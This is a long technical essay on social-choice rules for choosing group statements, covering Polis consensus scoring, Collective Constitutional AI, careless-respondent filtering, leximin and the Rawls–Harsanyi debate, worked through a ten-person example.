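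Adding the constant gives up scale invariance, so a person whose approvals are all low has less say than before. Without smoothing, P10's preference for C over A counted as five to one. With 0.05 added to both approvals, it counts as 0.15 to 0.07, or about two to one. Fain and colleagues avoid this by first rescaling everybody's utilities so that each person's best single item is worth 1. But rescaling brings back the original problem. P10's best approval is 0.10, so all of P10's approvals are multiplied by ten, and an added constant of 0.05 is then worth only 0.005 on the original scale. B overtakes A once P10's approval of A falls below 0.0138, close to the threshold of 0.0148 without smoothing.

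A large constant is a problem too. As $\ell$ grows, the logarithm becomes nearly linear over the range of possible approvals, and the ranking approaches the ranking by the mean. With $\ell=1$ and no rescaling, B narrowly beats A, which leaves P8 and P9, the sincere minority, worse off. The extra weight that the product gives to low approvals protects P8 and P9 but also makes P10 dangerous, and a constant reduces that weight for all three.

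### A product over groups instead of people

The product can also be made safer by multiplying the approval of groups, which is more stable than one person's approval. Polis, an open-source web application for gathering opinions, does this. Participants write short comments and vote agree, disagree or pass on each other's. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how the civic technologists who ran a public process called vTaiwan used it in Taiwan in 2015 to consult people about regulating Uber. The participants split into a group that favoured Uber and a group that opposed it, but both supported liability insurance for drivers.

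Polis finds such common ground with a formula that Small and colleagues call group-aware consensus and that its documentation calls group-informed consensus. For an opinion group $g$ and a comment $c$, let $N(g,c)$ be the number of votes on the comment from that group and $N_a(g,c)$ the number of those votes that agree. The program estimates the group's agreement rate and multiplies the rates of all the groups:

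$$P(g,c)=\frac{1+N_a(g,c)}{2+N(g,c)},\qquad C(c)=\prod_{g\in G}P(g,c)$$

The votes are real, so no model has to predict anybody's approval. (A pass is one of the three possible votes, so it lowers the rate as much as a disagreement does.)

The added 1 and 2 are pseudo-counts, equivalent to giving every group two imaginary votes, one that agrees and one that doesn't. A group with no votes on a comment gets a rate of 1/2. A one-person group gets 1/3 rather than 0 if that person votes no, and 2/3 rather than 1 if they vote yes. The Computational Democracy Project's documentation page *Group Informed Consensus* gives practical reasons for the pseudo-counts: they smooth the estimates when there are few votes and prevent division by zero.

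The smoothing also makes a group's power to block a statement depend on its size. With $n$ votes, a group's rate can range from $1/(n+2)$ to $(n+1)/(n+2)$, so going from unanimous support to unanimous opposition divides the product by $n+1$. A lone voter can halve the product, and a group of a hundred can divide it by 101. The formula is another version of the added constant, equivalent to adding $1/n$ to the plain agreement rate and then rescaling, so the smoothing is strong for tiny groups and almost disappears for large ones.

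A small group can still keep a comment's score low by voting together against it. The Computational Democracy Project intends this as a guard against the tyranny of the majority. It expects comments with 70–80% support in every group to score higher than comments that only the large groups like.

### How the grouping changes the winner

The same calculation can be applied to the running example if each predicted approval counts as a fraction of an agree vote. The table gives the product for each statement under three ways of dividing the ten people into groups, first with plain averages and then with pseudo-counts.

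| Groups | Plain averages: A / B / C | Winner | With pseudo-counts: A / B / C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1–P7; P8–P10 | 0.325 / 0.139 / 0.120 | A | 0.326 / 0.245 / 0.160 | A |
| P1–P7; P8–P9; P10 | 0.010 / 0.008 / 0.016 | C | 0.137 / 0.103 / 0.070 | A |
| P1–P9; P10 | 0.015 / 0.031 / 0.040 | C | 0.241 / 0.254 / 0.153 | B |

In the first row, P10 shares a group with P8 and P9, whose approval of A is 0.60, so the group's average for A is 0.41. A careless participant has little effect in such a group, since the average would still be 0.40 if P10's approval of A fell to zero.

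Putting P10 in a separate group without pseudo-counts restores the veto, and C wins under both of the lower groupings. Pseudo-counts remove the veto again because they bring all of P10's rates close to 1/3. In the last row, however, B wins because P8 and P9 are in the majority's group, where seven people who love B outnumber them, so their objection no longer prevents B from winning.

Small and colleagues say Polis needs at least dozens of participants, so ten people are too few, but its group-informed consensus depends on how people are grouped even with many participants. The program first fills each gap in the table of votes with the average vote on that comment. It then reduces the table to a two-dimensional map using principal components analysis, which finds the directions in which people differ most. Finally, it uses k-means, a standard algorithm that divides points into a fixed number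 of clusters, to split the map into two, three, four and five groups, and keeps the number of groups that separates the participants best.

The Computational Democracy Project's documentation page *Opinion Groups* says that "there is no one 'right way'" to detect groups and that k-means can find only limited kinds of pattern. The page on consensus says that the score can vary significantly with the groups. The score also depends on the number of groups, because the formula multiplies their levels of support without taking a root. A comment with 80% support in every group scores about 0.64 if there are two groups and 0.33 if there are five.

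### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic used this product to choose principles for a constitution, a written list of principles that a language model is trained to follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked 1,002 US adults which rules an AI chatbot should follow. The participants cast 38,252 votes on Polis. After moderation, 275 statements remained, and Polis divided the participants into two opinion groups.

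Huang and colleagues ranked the statements by group-aware consensus and took them from the top until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in the Anthropic-written constitution. This put the cut-off at a score of 0.723. Scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with an average of 0.64.

One person could hardly affect the result. If all the votes had gone to the 275 remaining statements, each statement would have had about 139 votes. The groups had 708 and 386 members in the raw data, so around 49 of those votes would have come from the smaller group. If one member of that group changed from agree to disagree, the group's agreement rate, and therefore the product, would move by at most about 0.02. Pseudo-counts would barely matter with this many votes. The paper's formula has none, and Huang and colleagues write that a score of 0 is possible, which pseudo-counts would rule out.

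Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), which announced the project, describes the rule as a threshold of consensus within both groups. That is roughly right, since a product of 0.723 requires at least 72.3% agreement in each group. But the threshold applied to the product, so a statement with 100% agreement in one group and 73% in the other would pass, while one with 84% in both would fail, even though its minimum agreement is higher.

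Two of the statements that failed for lack of consensus between the groups were opposites. One asked the AI to put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights, and the other asked it to put personal responsibility and individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The researchers had written both as seed statements to start the discussion. Without them, the constitution takes no direct position on a question that divided the public, but it does include an instruction to choose the response that "has the most good qualities". Selecting for agreement across groups favours principles that are hard to object to, much as C succeeds under the minimum because it is vague.

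We can't tell from the project's evaluations whether the product chose better principles than a simple average would have, because they compared the finished model with one trained on Anthropic's own constitution. The two formulas may have given similar lists, since Huang and colleagues found little polarisation. On the median statement, the shares of votes agreeing and disagreeing differed by 75 percentage points.

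### Dissent inside a group

Within each group, the formula takes a plain average, so a majority can outweigh a minority's objections. A principle that 15% of each group rejects scores 0.7225, almost exactly at the cut-off. If every participant voted on it, about 150 people could object without being counted as a separate group. If the same 150 people formed their own cluster and all voted no, the score would be close to zero.

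Huang and colleagues say the measure helps protect against the tyranny of the majority, but *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority", in which the principles that most participants choose would govern. The first description fits the smaller opinion group, whose opposition alone could keep a principle out. The second fits people who disagreed with the rest of their own group, since they had no more power than under an ordinary vote.

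Whether dissenters get a group depends on how they vote on everything else. The resident who cannot walk to the clinic may agree with the neighbours about parking, trees and bus routes, and object only to closing the street. A map built from all the votes would place this resident among those neighbours, where one objection barely changes the average. Small and colleagues report that the map's two dimensions captured 22% and 6.2% of the variation in votes in the Uber consultation. The clustering could not use the other 72%, which will usually include an objection that only a few people have to a single comment.

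## Removing careless participants before scoring

Deleting P10 from the running example makes the minimum objective select A, the compromise. A designer who wants to keep the minimum but worries about careless participants could therefore remove those people before computing any scores. Unlike ignoring the lowest few scores on each statement, removing participants requires somebody to judge who was careless. DeepMind used a statistical filter to make that judgement in its 2022 study.

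### The kappa filter

Bakker and colleagues had participants rate every statement once in random order and then again in a new random order. They took large differences between the two ratings as a sign that someone was responding at random. To measure the differences they used Cohen's kappa with linear weights, a standard statistic for agreement between two sets of ratings on an ordered scale. If $x_s$ and $y_s$ are one person's first and second ratings of statement $s$, and there are $m$ statements, then

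$$\kappa = 1-\frac{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{s}|x_s-y_s|}{\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{s}\sum_{t}|x_s-y_t|}$$

The numerator is the average gap between the two ratings of the same statement. The denominator is the average gap when every first rating is paired with every second rating, regardless of statement, which is the gap expected if a participant's second ratings were unrelated to their first. A participant who repeats every rating exactly gets a kappa of 1, and one who clicks at random gets a kappa of about 0.

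The team excluded participants with a kappa below 0.6. They chose this threshold because the kappas in early batches of training data formed two clusters, separated at about 0.6, and because psychometricians commonly treat 0.6 as the border between "moderate" and "substantial" agreement. The filter kept 1,028 of 1,524 participants in the training data (67%) and 1,164 of 1,687 in the evaluation data (69%).

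Bakker and colleagues call this threshold relatively lenient, but its strictness depends on how much of the scale a person uses. A kappa of 0.6 means that the average gap between a person's two ratings of a statement is 40% of the gap expected by chance. For someone who uses all seven points equally often, the chance gap is 2.29 points, so they pass if their two ratings differ by up to 0.91 points on average. Someone who dislikes every statement and rates half of them 1 and half 2 has a chance gap of only 0.5 points, so they fail if they change more than one rating in five by a single point. If they rate every statement 1 both times, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

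The filter is therefore most likely to remove people who reject everything, and some of them are the dissenters whom the minimum objective is meant to protect. This effect was probably weaker in the DeepMind sessions, because each participant had one reliability score across four questions. Somebody who rejects every statement about one question may well like some statements about the other three. A council that asks only one question would not have this safeguard.

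Filtering also makes unanimity easier. At a retention rate of 69%, a group of five has on average about 3.5 members left in the evaluation data. The unanimous support the study found on divisive questions may therefore often have been agreement among three or four people.

### What the filter does not reach

Bakker and colleagues removed the unreliable participants' ratings before training the reward model, so the model learned from people who had apparently read the statements. This does little for the next group that uses the system, because the program has only a paragraph from P10 when it selects a statement.

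The study did have some checks on those paragraphs. They had to contain between 10 and 200 words, the text box blocked pasting, and if someone missed the five-minute limit the program left their opinion out when it generated the drafts. An empty opinion was therefore unlikely to decide anything, but ten words about football could, since the reward model would still output a number for each draft. (Participants also took a comprehension test, but the team excluded nobody at that stage.)

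If unreliable raters were spread across the groups at random, only 16% of groups of five would have had none. Many of these people may have written good paragraphs despite rating inconsistently, but one bad paragraph is enough to make a group's lowest predicted approval misleading.

A system with several rounds could use the ratings from one question to decide whose predicted approvals count on the next. Kappas computed from one question's ratings would be very noisy, though, since each training round had only six statements.

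### How common carelessness is, and how researchers detect it

Ward and Meade (2023), in *Dealing with Careless Responding in Survey Data*, define careless responding as failing to read the questions or give them enough attention, and consider online surveys particularly prone to it. Bowling, Huang and DeSimone (2025), in their review *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments*, put the share of notably careless responses at 5% to 15%, a range from a 2012 study. They add that far more people may be careless for part of a survey.

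Researchers look for careless answering in several ways. Attention checks are questions with an obvious answer, such as whether the respondent works 14 months in a year, or instructions to tick a particular box. Timing rules flag people who answer too fast, and one common cutoff is two seconds per question. Researchers also look for long runs of identical answers, or for answers that vary unusually little.

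These methods flag different people as careless. *Variability and stability of autistic traits in the general population* applied four pattern checks to 3,428 people. The check for long runs flagged 55, a check for inconsistent answers flagged 414, and 602 people failed at least one of the four. Failure rates on attention checks also vary. In a survey described in *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries*, 4% of the people who reached the first check failed it, and 24% of those who reached the second failed that one.

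Attention checks and timing rules would be easy to add to a system that writes group statements. Pattern checks are riskier. Bowling and colleagues give twenty consecutive answers of "strongly disagree" as an example of a suspicious run, but recommend the method only for questions that cover distinct subjects. Sixteen drafts about closing one street to cars all cover the same subject, so a resident who sincerely rejects every draft would produce this kind of run.

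Random answers also tend to average near the middle of the scale. Attentive members score a good draft above the middle, so the careless member sets the minimum. This may not change the winner. If P10's predicted approval were 0.50 for all three statements in the running example, P10 would be the lowest scorer on A, but A would still win. C can win only if P10's predicted approval of A falls below 0.40.

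### Opinions written by a language model

Careless participants can now use AI to write answers that look careful. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey about drones in mid-2025 on two websites that recruit paid participants. They flagged people who admitted using AI, who both copied survey text and pasted in outside text, or who pasted something for every open question. This flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, but they could not confirm who had actually used AI.

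Other estimates are far lower. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and around 16% of those from Mechanical Turk. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had earlier shown that an AI agent could get through online surveys, objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outside researchers examine its detection tool.

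The two studies partly measure different things. Xu and Malkin counted people who use a language model to help with their answers, while the Prolific study was mainly about agents that complete a survey by themselves. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Reply to Westwood* and argue that alarming claims about AI contamination confuse the two. One of the five authors works for Prolific, and another used to advise it. For a group statement, people using a language model for help are probably the more pressing problem, since the program's choice depends on a written opinion.

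The older checks are poor at catching AI-written answers. The participants whom Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI were not faster than the others (their median time was 607 seconds against 372, though the difference was not statistically significant). Of those suspected, 67.4% answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9% of the rest. Xu and Malkin suggest that some of them had AI write the text answers and then clicked through the multiple-choice questions without much attention. In the DeepMind system, a participant like this might later fail the kappa filter, but by then their fluent paragraph would have influenced the selection.

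A chatbot-written paragraph would probably produce the lowest score less often than an off-topic one. The suspected AI answers covered a median of four themes, against one in the other answers, and resembled each other more. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a review of the evidence, warns that even modest contamination can make extreme attitudes look milder. The greater danger may be to a dissenter. If the resident who cannot walk to the clinic asks a chatbot to write the paragraph, the objection could end up as one consideration among four. The reward model might then predict moderate approval of A, and choosing by the lowest score would no longer protect that resident.

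DeepMind blocked pasting, but when Xu and Malkin did the same on Mechanical Turk, 29.4% of the responses were of low quality, including some unrelated to the question. They estimated that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used a language model. Blocking pasting could therefore replace some bland paragraphs with off-topic ones, which are more dangerous when statements are chosen by their lowest predicted approval.

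### Who fails the checks

People who fail attention checks differ from those who pass. The checks in the 68-country survey mostly removed the kinds of people known to fail such checks, who are younger, male and less educated. Failures were common in Brazil, India and Türkiye and much rarer in Romania, Uruguay and the United Kingdom.

Two studies of US students found racial differences in who failed checks or was excluded. In *Data Quality and Study Compliance Among College Students Across 2 Recruitment Sources*, participants who identified as Black or African American were more likely to fail at least one check, while age and gender made no significant difference. *Negative interpretation bias and emotional responses to positive contexts* excluded 65 of its 203 students, most of them for failing attention checks. The excluded students were more likely to be Black or Middle Eastern. Both samples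 are small, and neither study explains the difference.

Mental health may also affect who fails attention checks. *Standard experimental paradigm designs and data exclusion practices in cognitive psychology* compares 33 people who repeatedly failed attention checks with 919 who met every criterion. The groups differed on eight of ten questionnaires, including those on anxiety, ADHD and autism. Part of this difference may be an artefact, because careless participants also answer the questionnaires carelessly, and random answers pull scores towards the middle of each scale. But if any of the difference is real, attention checks remove some people because they find it hard to concentrate.

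None of these studies used the kappa filter, so its effect on different groups is unknown. Even if the people it removed were inattentive, and removing each of them was therefore defensible, the remaining group can be less representative than the original one. This matters more when a statement is presented as the view of a town's residents than it does in most psychology experiments.

### When P10 was sincere

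Suppose that P10 is the resident who cannot walk to the clinic. Deleting P10 still makes statement A win, but the group has then adopted a street closure without counting the views of the person it harms most. A's lowest approval also rises from 0.02 to 0.60, which looks like an improvement even though nobody has changed their mind.

P10's identity as a careless participant or a sincere objector can't be determined from the scores alone. Suppose that, of 1,000 participants, 100 are careless and 50 sincerely object to every draft. If 10% of the careless participants and 60% of the objectors have predicted approvals of 0.10 or lower for every draft, deleting everyone with such scores would remove 10 careless participants and 30 sincere objectors. With other proportions, it could remove more careless participants than objectors, so a designer needs some evidence besides the scores.

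### Asking the lowest scorer first

P10 is one source of such evidence. Before excluding anyone, the system could show the lowest scorer the leading statements and ask for a rating, a reason, or both. DeepMind allowed about a minute to rate each statement, so rating three would take about three minutes.

A real rating replaces the prediction, which fixes the case where the reward model predicted wrongly from the paragraph. If P10 likes A, then A wins and nobody has to be excluded. The rating also helps to identify random clicking, because someone who clicks at random on a seven-point scale has only a 2.3% chance of giving all three statements a 1 or a 2. A person who always clicks the first button would still look like a dissenter, so the system should add a statement with the opposite meaning, such as one in favor of keeping the street open to cars.

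But if P10 is sincere, the minimum objective still selects C after P10 confirms the low ratings. If P10 also explains about the clinic, the language model can draft a fourth statement with an exemption for disabled residents, which P10 and most of the others might accept.

Reasons are a worse basis for deciding whom to exclude. A language model can write a plausible one in seconds, and people don't reliably spot this. In Xu and Malkin's study, two researchers read the answers and judged 11 participants to be genuine who had been flagged for copying and pasting or for admitting that they used AI. Judging reasons by their quality would also favour confident writers over people who struggle with the language. It seems safer to use the rating to decide whether P10 stays in, and to use the reason to improve the drafts.

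There is little evidence on how well asking again works. Xu and Malkin note that Prolific requires researchers to give participants a second chance after a wrong answer to a comprehension question, but they do not report what AI users do with it. The 33 people in the mental health comparison had received feedback and several attempts at each check, so second chances are not enough for everyone. Questioning only the lowest scorer could also pressure dissenters to give in, especially in a group of five where everyone is waiting. Asking a randomly chosen member the same questions each time would make the request less pointed.

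## Leximin: moving to the next-lowest person when the lowest are tied

A designer who keeps P10 in the group can still refine the minimum objective by adding a tie-breaker for when P10's approvals are equal. Leximin, short for lexicographic maximin, compares the lowest approvals first and moves to the second lowest only if the lowest are tied. In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) credit the rule to the economist Amartya Sen, who defined it in relation to Rawls's work. Harsanyi notes that Rawls favoured this version where a more specific principle was needed.

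For a set of finished drafts the procedure is short:

1. Sort each statement's predicted approvals from lowest to highest.
2. Keep the statements whose first number is highest.
3. If several remain, keep those whose second number is highest, and carry on along the lists until one statement is left or the numbers run out.

Write $u_{(1)}(X)\le\dots\le u_{(n)}(X)$ for the sorted approvals of statement $X$. Then $X$ beats $Y$ if there is a position $k$ such that

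$$u_{(j)}(X)=u_{(j)}(Y)\ \text{ for all } j<k,\qquad u_{(k)}(X)>u_{(k)}(Y)$$

The second number on a statement's list comes from the person with the second-lowest predicted approval of that statement, so it may come from a different person from one statement to another.

If the running example had a fourth statement, D, with an approval of 0.10 from P10 and 0.20 from everyone else, the minimum objective would rate C and D equally, even though nine people prefer C and nobody prefers D. Leximin would pick C. It never picks a statement that is worse for some people and better for none than another available statement, because lowering some approvals without raising any lowers the first entry that changes in the list sorted from lowest to highest.

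### Why P10 still decides

P10's approvals of A, B and C are 0.02, 0.04 and 0.10. They aren't tied, so leximin stops at the first comparison and picks C, just as the minimum does.

P10 keeps the veto under leximin, because the top two drafts will almost never tie on P10's approval. A reward model outputs numbers on a continuous scale, so exact ties are rare. Even if a program rounded the numbers to four decimal places, and P10's approvals of 16 drafts were spread evenly at random between 0 and 0.1, the top two would tie less than 1% of the time.

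Leximin's refinement is useful when people rate statements in coarse steps, because ties are then common. If the participants used a seven-point scale and P10 gave all three statements a 1, leximin would move on to P8 and P9, whose preference for the compromise would make A win. The refinement is nearly useless when a model predicts the ratings as decimals, because exact ties are then rare.

### Rounding the scores

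A designer can create ties by rounding. This table shows the sorted approvals after rounding to the nearest quarter.

| | Lowest | Second and third | Fourth to tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (compromise) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| B (majority's view) | 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| C (vague) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All three tie on the lowest approval. B drops out at the second place, and A beats C at the fourth.

Counting in quarters turns each list into a ten-digit number: 0223333333 for A, 0114444444 for B and 0222222222 for C. Leximin picks the largest, here A. No single formula can reproduce leximin's ranking in every problem. But a weighted sum of the sorted approvals can do so when any two different scores are at least some fixed step apart, a result that Hartman, Hassidim and colleagues (2023) credit to Yager in *Leximin Approximation*. With quarters, each person's weight only needs to be four times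 that of the next person up, which makes the lowest of ten people count about 260,000 times as much as the highest. Leximin applies just as strictly to any differences that remain after rounding.

It also throws away differences that may matter. Approvals of 0.13 and 0.37 both round to 0.25, so a dissenter's approval could nearly triple without affecting the choice. Rounding even loses the property that leximin was meant to add, since a statement that everyone rates 0.64 ties with one that everyone rates 0.86. (Settling the remaining ties by leximin on the exact scores restores it.)

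The bins are arbitrary too. If P10's approval of C were 0.13 instead of 0.10, it would round up to 0.25 and C would win again. C also wins if the program rounds to the nearest tenth. If it rounds to the nearest whole number, every approval becomes 0 or 1, and leximin picks the statement that the most people accept, which is A, with nine people against seven for B and none for C. Very fine bins give the same result as the minimum, and very coarse ones give the same result as a headcount, in which a dissenter has one vote like everybody else. I know of no principle for choosing a quarter over other bin widths between these extremes.

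Rounding boundaries cause more trouble when there are more drafts. Suppose P10's approvals of 16 drafts are spread evenly at random between 0 and 0.15. Each has a one-in-six chance of exceeding 0.125 and rounding up to 0.25, so there is a 95% chance that at least one does. If nobody else's approval of those drafts rounds to 0, the other nine people's approvals can decide only among the drafts that rounded up, typically two or three.

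### Tolerances and estimation error

Another option is to treat two approvals as tied if they differ by less than some tolerance, but comparisons between pairs of statements can then form a cycle. With a tolerance of 0.05, this happens if the two lowest approvals are 0.00 and 0.90 for statement X, 0.04 and 0.60 for Y, and 0.08 and 0.30 for Z. X beats Y and Y beats Z on the second-lowest approval, because the lowest approvals in each pair count as tied, but Z beats X on the lowest.

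The circle disappears if the program keeps every statement whose lowest approval is within the tolerance of the highest such value, then applies the same test to the second-lowest approval, and so on. In the running example, this selects A if the tolerance is 0.08 or more and C if it is smaller.

In *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) show that even a tiny tolerance can greatly change the errors further down the list. They want a model's predictions to minimise the highest error rate among several demographic groups, then the second highest, and so on. In their example, classifier $h_1$ has error rates of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three groups, and classifier $h_2$ has $0.5+2a$, 0 and 0.5, for any small $a > 0$. Choosing between the classifiers at random is also allowed. An exact solution uses only $h_1$, because any use of $h_2$ pushes the highest error above 0.5.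 But if the highest error may be as large as $0.5+a$, each classifier can be used with probability one half, which gives expected errors of $0.5+a$, 0.25 and 0.25. This halves the second-highest error and raises the third from 0 to 0.25.

Diana and colleagues count a model as approximately leximin if some set of small slacks, none larger than a chosen limit, would let it pass every stage to within that limit. A more obvious definition would require each sorted error to be at most slightly above its value in the exact solution, but the coin toss fails that test even though it results from a tiny mistake about the worst group. Diana and colleagues prove that a model that meets their definition on a sample also approximately meets it in the population, with high probability, if the sample has enough data from each group. That condition is hard to meet here because P10 is a group of one who has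 written one paragraph.

Hartman and colleagues reject two other definitions of approximate leximin. Suppose the exact leximin solution gives three people 1, 2 and 3, and the permitted error is 10%. The first definition accepts any solution that reaches 90% of each number. It would accept 0.9, 1.8 and 2.7, even if lowering the first number to 0.9 made 1,000 possible for the other two. The second requires 90% of what becomes possible after each relaxation. The second person would then need at least 900, so the exact solution would fail.

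Their own definition compares solutions in pairs. With an additive error $\varepsilon$ and no multiplicative error, $Y$ counts as substantially better than $X$ if there is a position $k$ such that

$$u_{(j)}(Y)\ge u_{(j)}(X)\ \text{ for all } j<k,\qquad u_{(k)}(Y)>u_{(k)}(X)+\varepsilon$$

A solution is acceptable if no other solution is substantially better. The exact leximin solution is always acceptable, and the lowest value in any acceptable solution is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. There is also an algorithm for problems too large to solve exactly. If each step of the search is guaranteed to reach at least 90% of the best value, the final answer satisfies the multiplicative version of the definition at about 89%, regardless of the number of people.

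With $\varepsilon=0.10$, A and C are both acceptable in the running example. B isn't, because C has a higher lowest approval and beats B by 0.20 on the second lowest. The definition identifies the answers that are defensible given the error, but the designer needs another rule to choose between them, such as taking the one with the higher mean approval, which is A.

These methods are designed for small errors. If P10 was careless, their predicted approval could be wrong by 0.5, and an $\varepsilon$ that large accepts all three statements.

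### Selecting citizens' assemblies

Leximin works better where many options share the same best minimum, and it is regularly used in one such case, selecting citizens' assemblies. These are panels of randomly selected people who deliberate on a policy question. Organisers invite thousands of people, and a program draws the panel from those who volunteer. The panel has to meet quotas for features such as gender, age and education, which usually makes it impossible to give every volunteer the same chance of being chosen.

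*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) presents LEXIMIN, a program that calculates a lottery over panels that meet the quotas. The lottery makes the lowest individual chance of selection as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. By June 2021 the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits assemblies, had used the program for more than 40 panels.

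The team compared LEXIMIN with the foundation's previous program on data from ten assemblies. In nine of them, the older program gave some volunteers almost no chance of being selected. In the largest, which had 1,727 volunteers for 110 places, the average chance was 6.4%, and the lowest was at most 0.03% under the old program and 2.6% under LEXIMIN. Raising the minimum helped many volunteers, not just a few outliers. In the median assembly, 46% of volunteers had a lower chance under the old program than anyone had under LEXIMIN.

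LEXIMIN calculates the chances itself, so they contain no prediction error. It also adjusts a lottery rather than choosing from a fixed set of drafts, so many lotteries may raise the lowest chance as far as it can go. The later steps choose among those lotteries. With 16 drafts, the first step usually leaves only one.

Leximin has a weakness when volunteers can lie about themselves. Suppose 90 graduates and 10 non-graduates volunteer for a panel of ten that must include five of each. A graduate has a 5.6% chance of selection and a non-graduate 50%. A graduate who falsely claims to have no degree raises their own chance to 45%. The quotas create this incentive under any selection rule, but leximin works upwards from the lowest chances and puts no ceiling on the highest ones. Baharav and Flanigan (2024) study how to make selection robust to manipulation in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent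 Sortition*.

### Harsanyi against Rawls

Leximin differs from maximin only when there are ties, so Harsanyi's objections to maximin apply to it almost unchanged. In one of his examples, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two pneumonia patients. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Maximin gives the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off. In another example, a society could pay for a very expensive treatment that slightly improves the condition of one severely disabled person, but only by denying higher education to some of its most gifted members. Maximin requires the treatment no matter how many people lose their education or how much they wanted it.

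Rawls knew that his principle had such implications and defended them with Kant's idea that people should treat one another as ends and not only as means. On this view, sacrificing the worst-off person because others would benefit more uses that person as a means. Harsanyi replied that refusing someone a resource they had no prior right to is not using them. He added that the argument also counts against Rawls, because if it is wrong to put one person's important need ahead of another's minor one, it must be worse to put the minor need first. The nine people who lose 3.2 points of approval so that P10 can gain 0.08 could make the same complaint.

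Rawls defended maximin as a macro principle, and Harsanyi replied by asking whether there was some number of people at which the principles of morality change. Harsanyi missed part of Rawls's point, because besides affecting more people than a doctor's decision, a tax system shapes the social position from which they live their whole lives.

Harsanyi also thought that maximin and utilitarianism would recommend much the same thing in most everyday situations. DeepMind found no benefit from choosing by the minimum, which is compatible with his view. His case against maximin is based on situations where the two recommend different things, and an outlier produces such a situation.

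### The axioms that lead to leximin

Leximin has a defence that doesn't depend on Rawls. The economist Peter Hammond showed that it follows from a condition about conflicts between two people, now called Hammond equity. Suppose everyone except $i$ and $j$ is indifferent between statements $X$ and $Y$, and

$$u_i(Y)<u_i(X)<u_j(X)<u_j(Y)$$

If person $i$ is worse off than person $j$ under both statements and prefers $X$, Hammond equity requires the group to prefer $X$, regardless of how much $i$ gains and $j$ loses.

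D'Aspremont and Gevers use Hammond's argument to prove that, with at least three statements to rank, leximin is the only rule that satisfies this condition and three others. First, the ranking of two statements must depend only on people's approvals of those two. Second, swapping participants' names must not change the ranking. Third, a statement that is better for someone and worse for nobody must rank higher.

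Repeatedly siding with the worse-off person in two-person conflicts can add up to large losses for everyone else. Suppose statement A is changed so that P1's approval falls from 0.80 to 0.40 and P10's rises by a little under 0.009. This counts as an improvement under Hammond equity because P10 is worse off than P1 both before and after. Repeating the change with each of the other eight people in turn leads to statement C, where P10 is at 0.10 and everyone else is at 0.40. Anyone who accepts each of the nine steps as an improvement, and accepts that a chain of improvements is an improvement, has to prefer C to A.

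Weakening the condition slightly may not be enough to avoid leximin. *Hammond Equity* (Tungodden, 1999) derives leximin from a much weaker requirement about two people.

D'Aspremont and Gevers derive leximin in a second way, starting from which comparisons between people are meaningful. Suppose we can compare people's levels of approval but not their gains, so we can say who is lowest but not who gains more. Leximin then follows from four conditions a designer might want anyway: the three above and the requirement that people who are indifferent between all the alternatives have no influence. A further condition excludes the mirror image of leximin, which gives priority to the best-off. If we can compare gains but not levels, the three conditions above lead to the mean instead.

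Reward models trained on pairwise comparisons, like DeepMind's, learn the gaps between a person's scores but not their overall level. If those gaps are comparable between people, the scores resemble the kind of information that leads to the mean rather than to leximin.

### Fleurbaey and Tungodden's dilemma

Hammond equity ignores how much each person gains or loses, so a natural compromise would protect the worst-off only from large sacrifices. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives an example where this seems right. Jones is trapped in a television transmitter room, receiving painful electric shocks, and rescuers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup broadcast. Scanlon thinks they should free him immediately, however many people are watching.

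Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010), in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, prove that this moderate position is hard to hold. Sakamoto (2025), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, sets out their conditions formally:

- **Minimal non-aggregation.** There are a lower threshold $\theta_p$, a higher threshold $\theta_r$, a large amount $\alpha$ and a smaller amount $\beta$ such that the following change is never for the worse. The worst-off person gains at least $\alpha$ and is still no higher than $\theta_p$, some or all of the best-off people, who start at $\theta_r$ or above, lose at most $\beta$ each, and nobody else is affected.
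- **Pigou-Dalton transfer.** Moving approval from a higher person to a lower one, without reversing their order or changing the total, is never for the worse.
- **Replication invariance.** If every person is replaced by the same number of identical copies, the ranking stays the same.
- **Weak Pareto.** A change that makes everyone better off is an improvement.

Any transitive ranking that meets these four conditions must prefer the statement with the higher minimum. It can break ties between equal minimums in any way, so leximin is one of the rules that qualify.

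The running example shows how a rule against large sacrifices can end up requiring them. Let $\theta_p=0.30$, $\theta_r=0.40$, $\alpha=0.20$ and $\beta=0.01$. Replace each of the ten people with 100 copies and start from statement A. Raise the predicted approval of one copy of P10 by 0.20, and lower that of each of the 700 majority members by 0.01. Under Non-aggregation this is an improvement, because a large gain for one badly-off person outweighs tiny losses for many well-off people. Then share the 0.20 equally among the 100 copies of P10. This is an improvement under Pigou-Dalton, and it leaves each copy with a gain of 0.002.

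Repeat this 20 times and the majority is down to 0.60, level with the copies of P8 and P9. Another 20 rounds, now at the expense of all 900, bring them to 0.40 and the copies of P10 to 0.10. That is 100 copies of statement C. By replication invariance, C is at least as good as A for the original ten. (With 200 copies and 41 rounds, the chain ends at a point worse than C for everybody, which makes C strictly better.)

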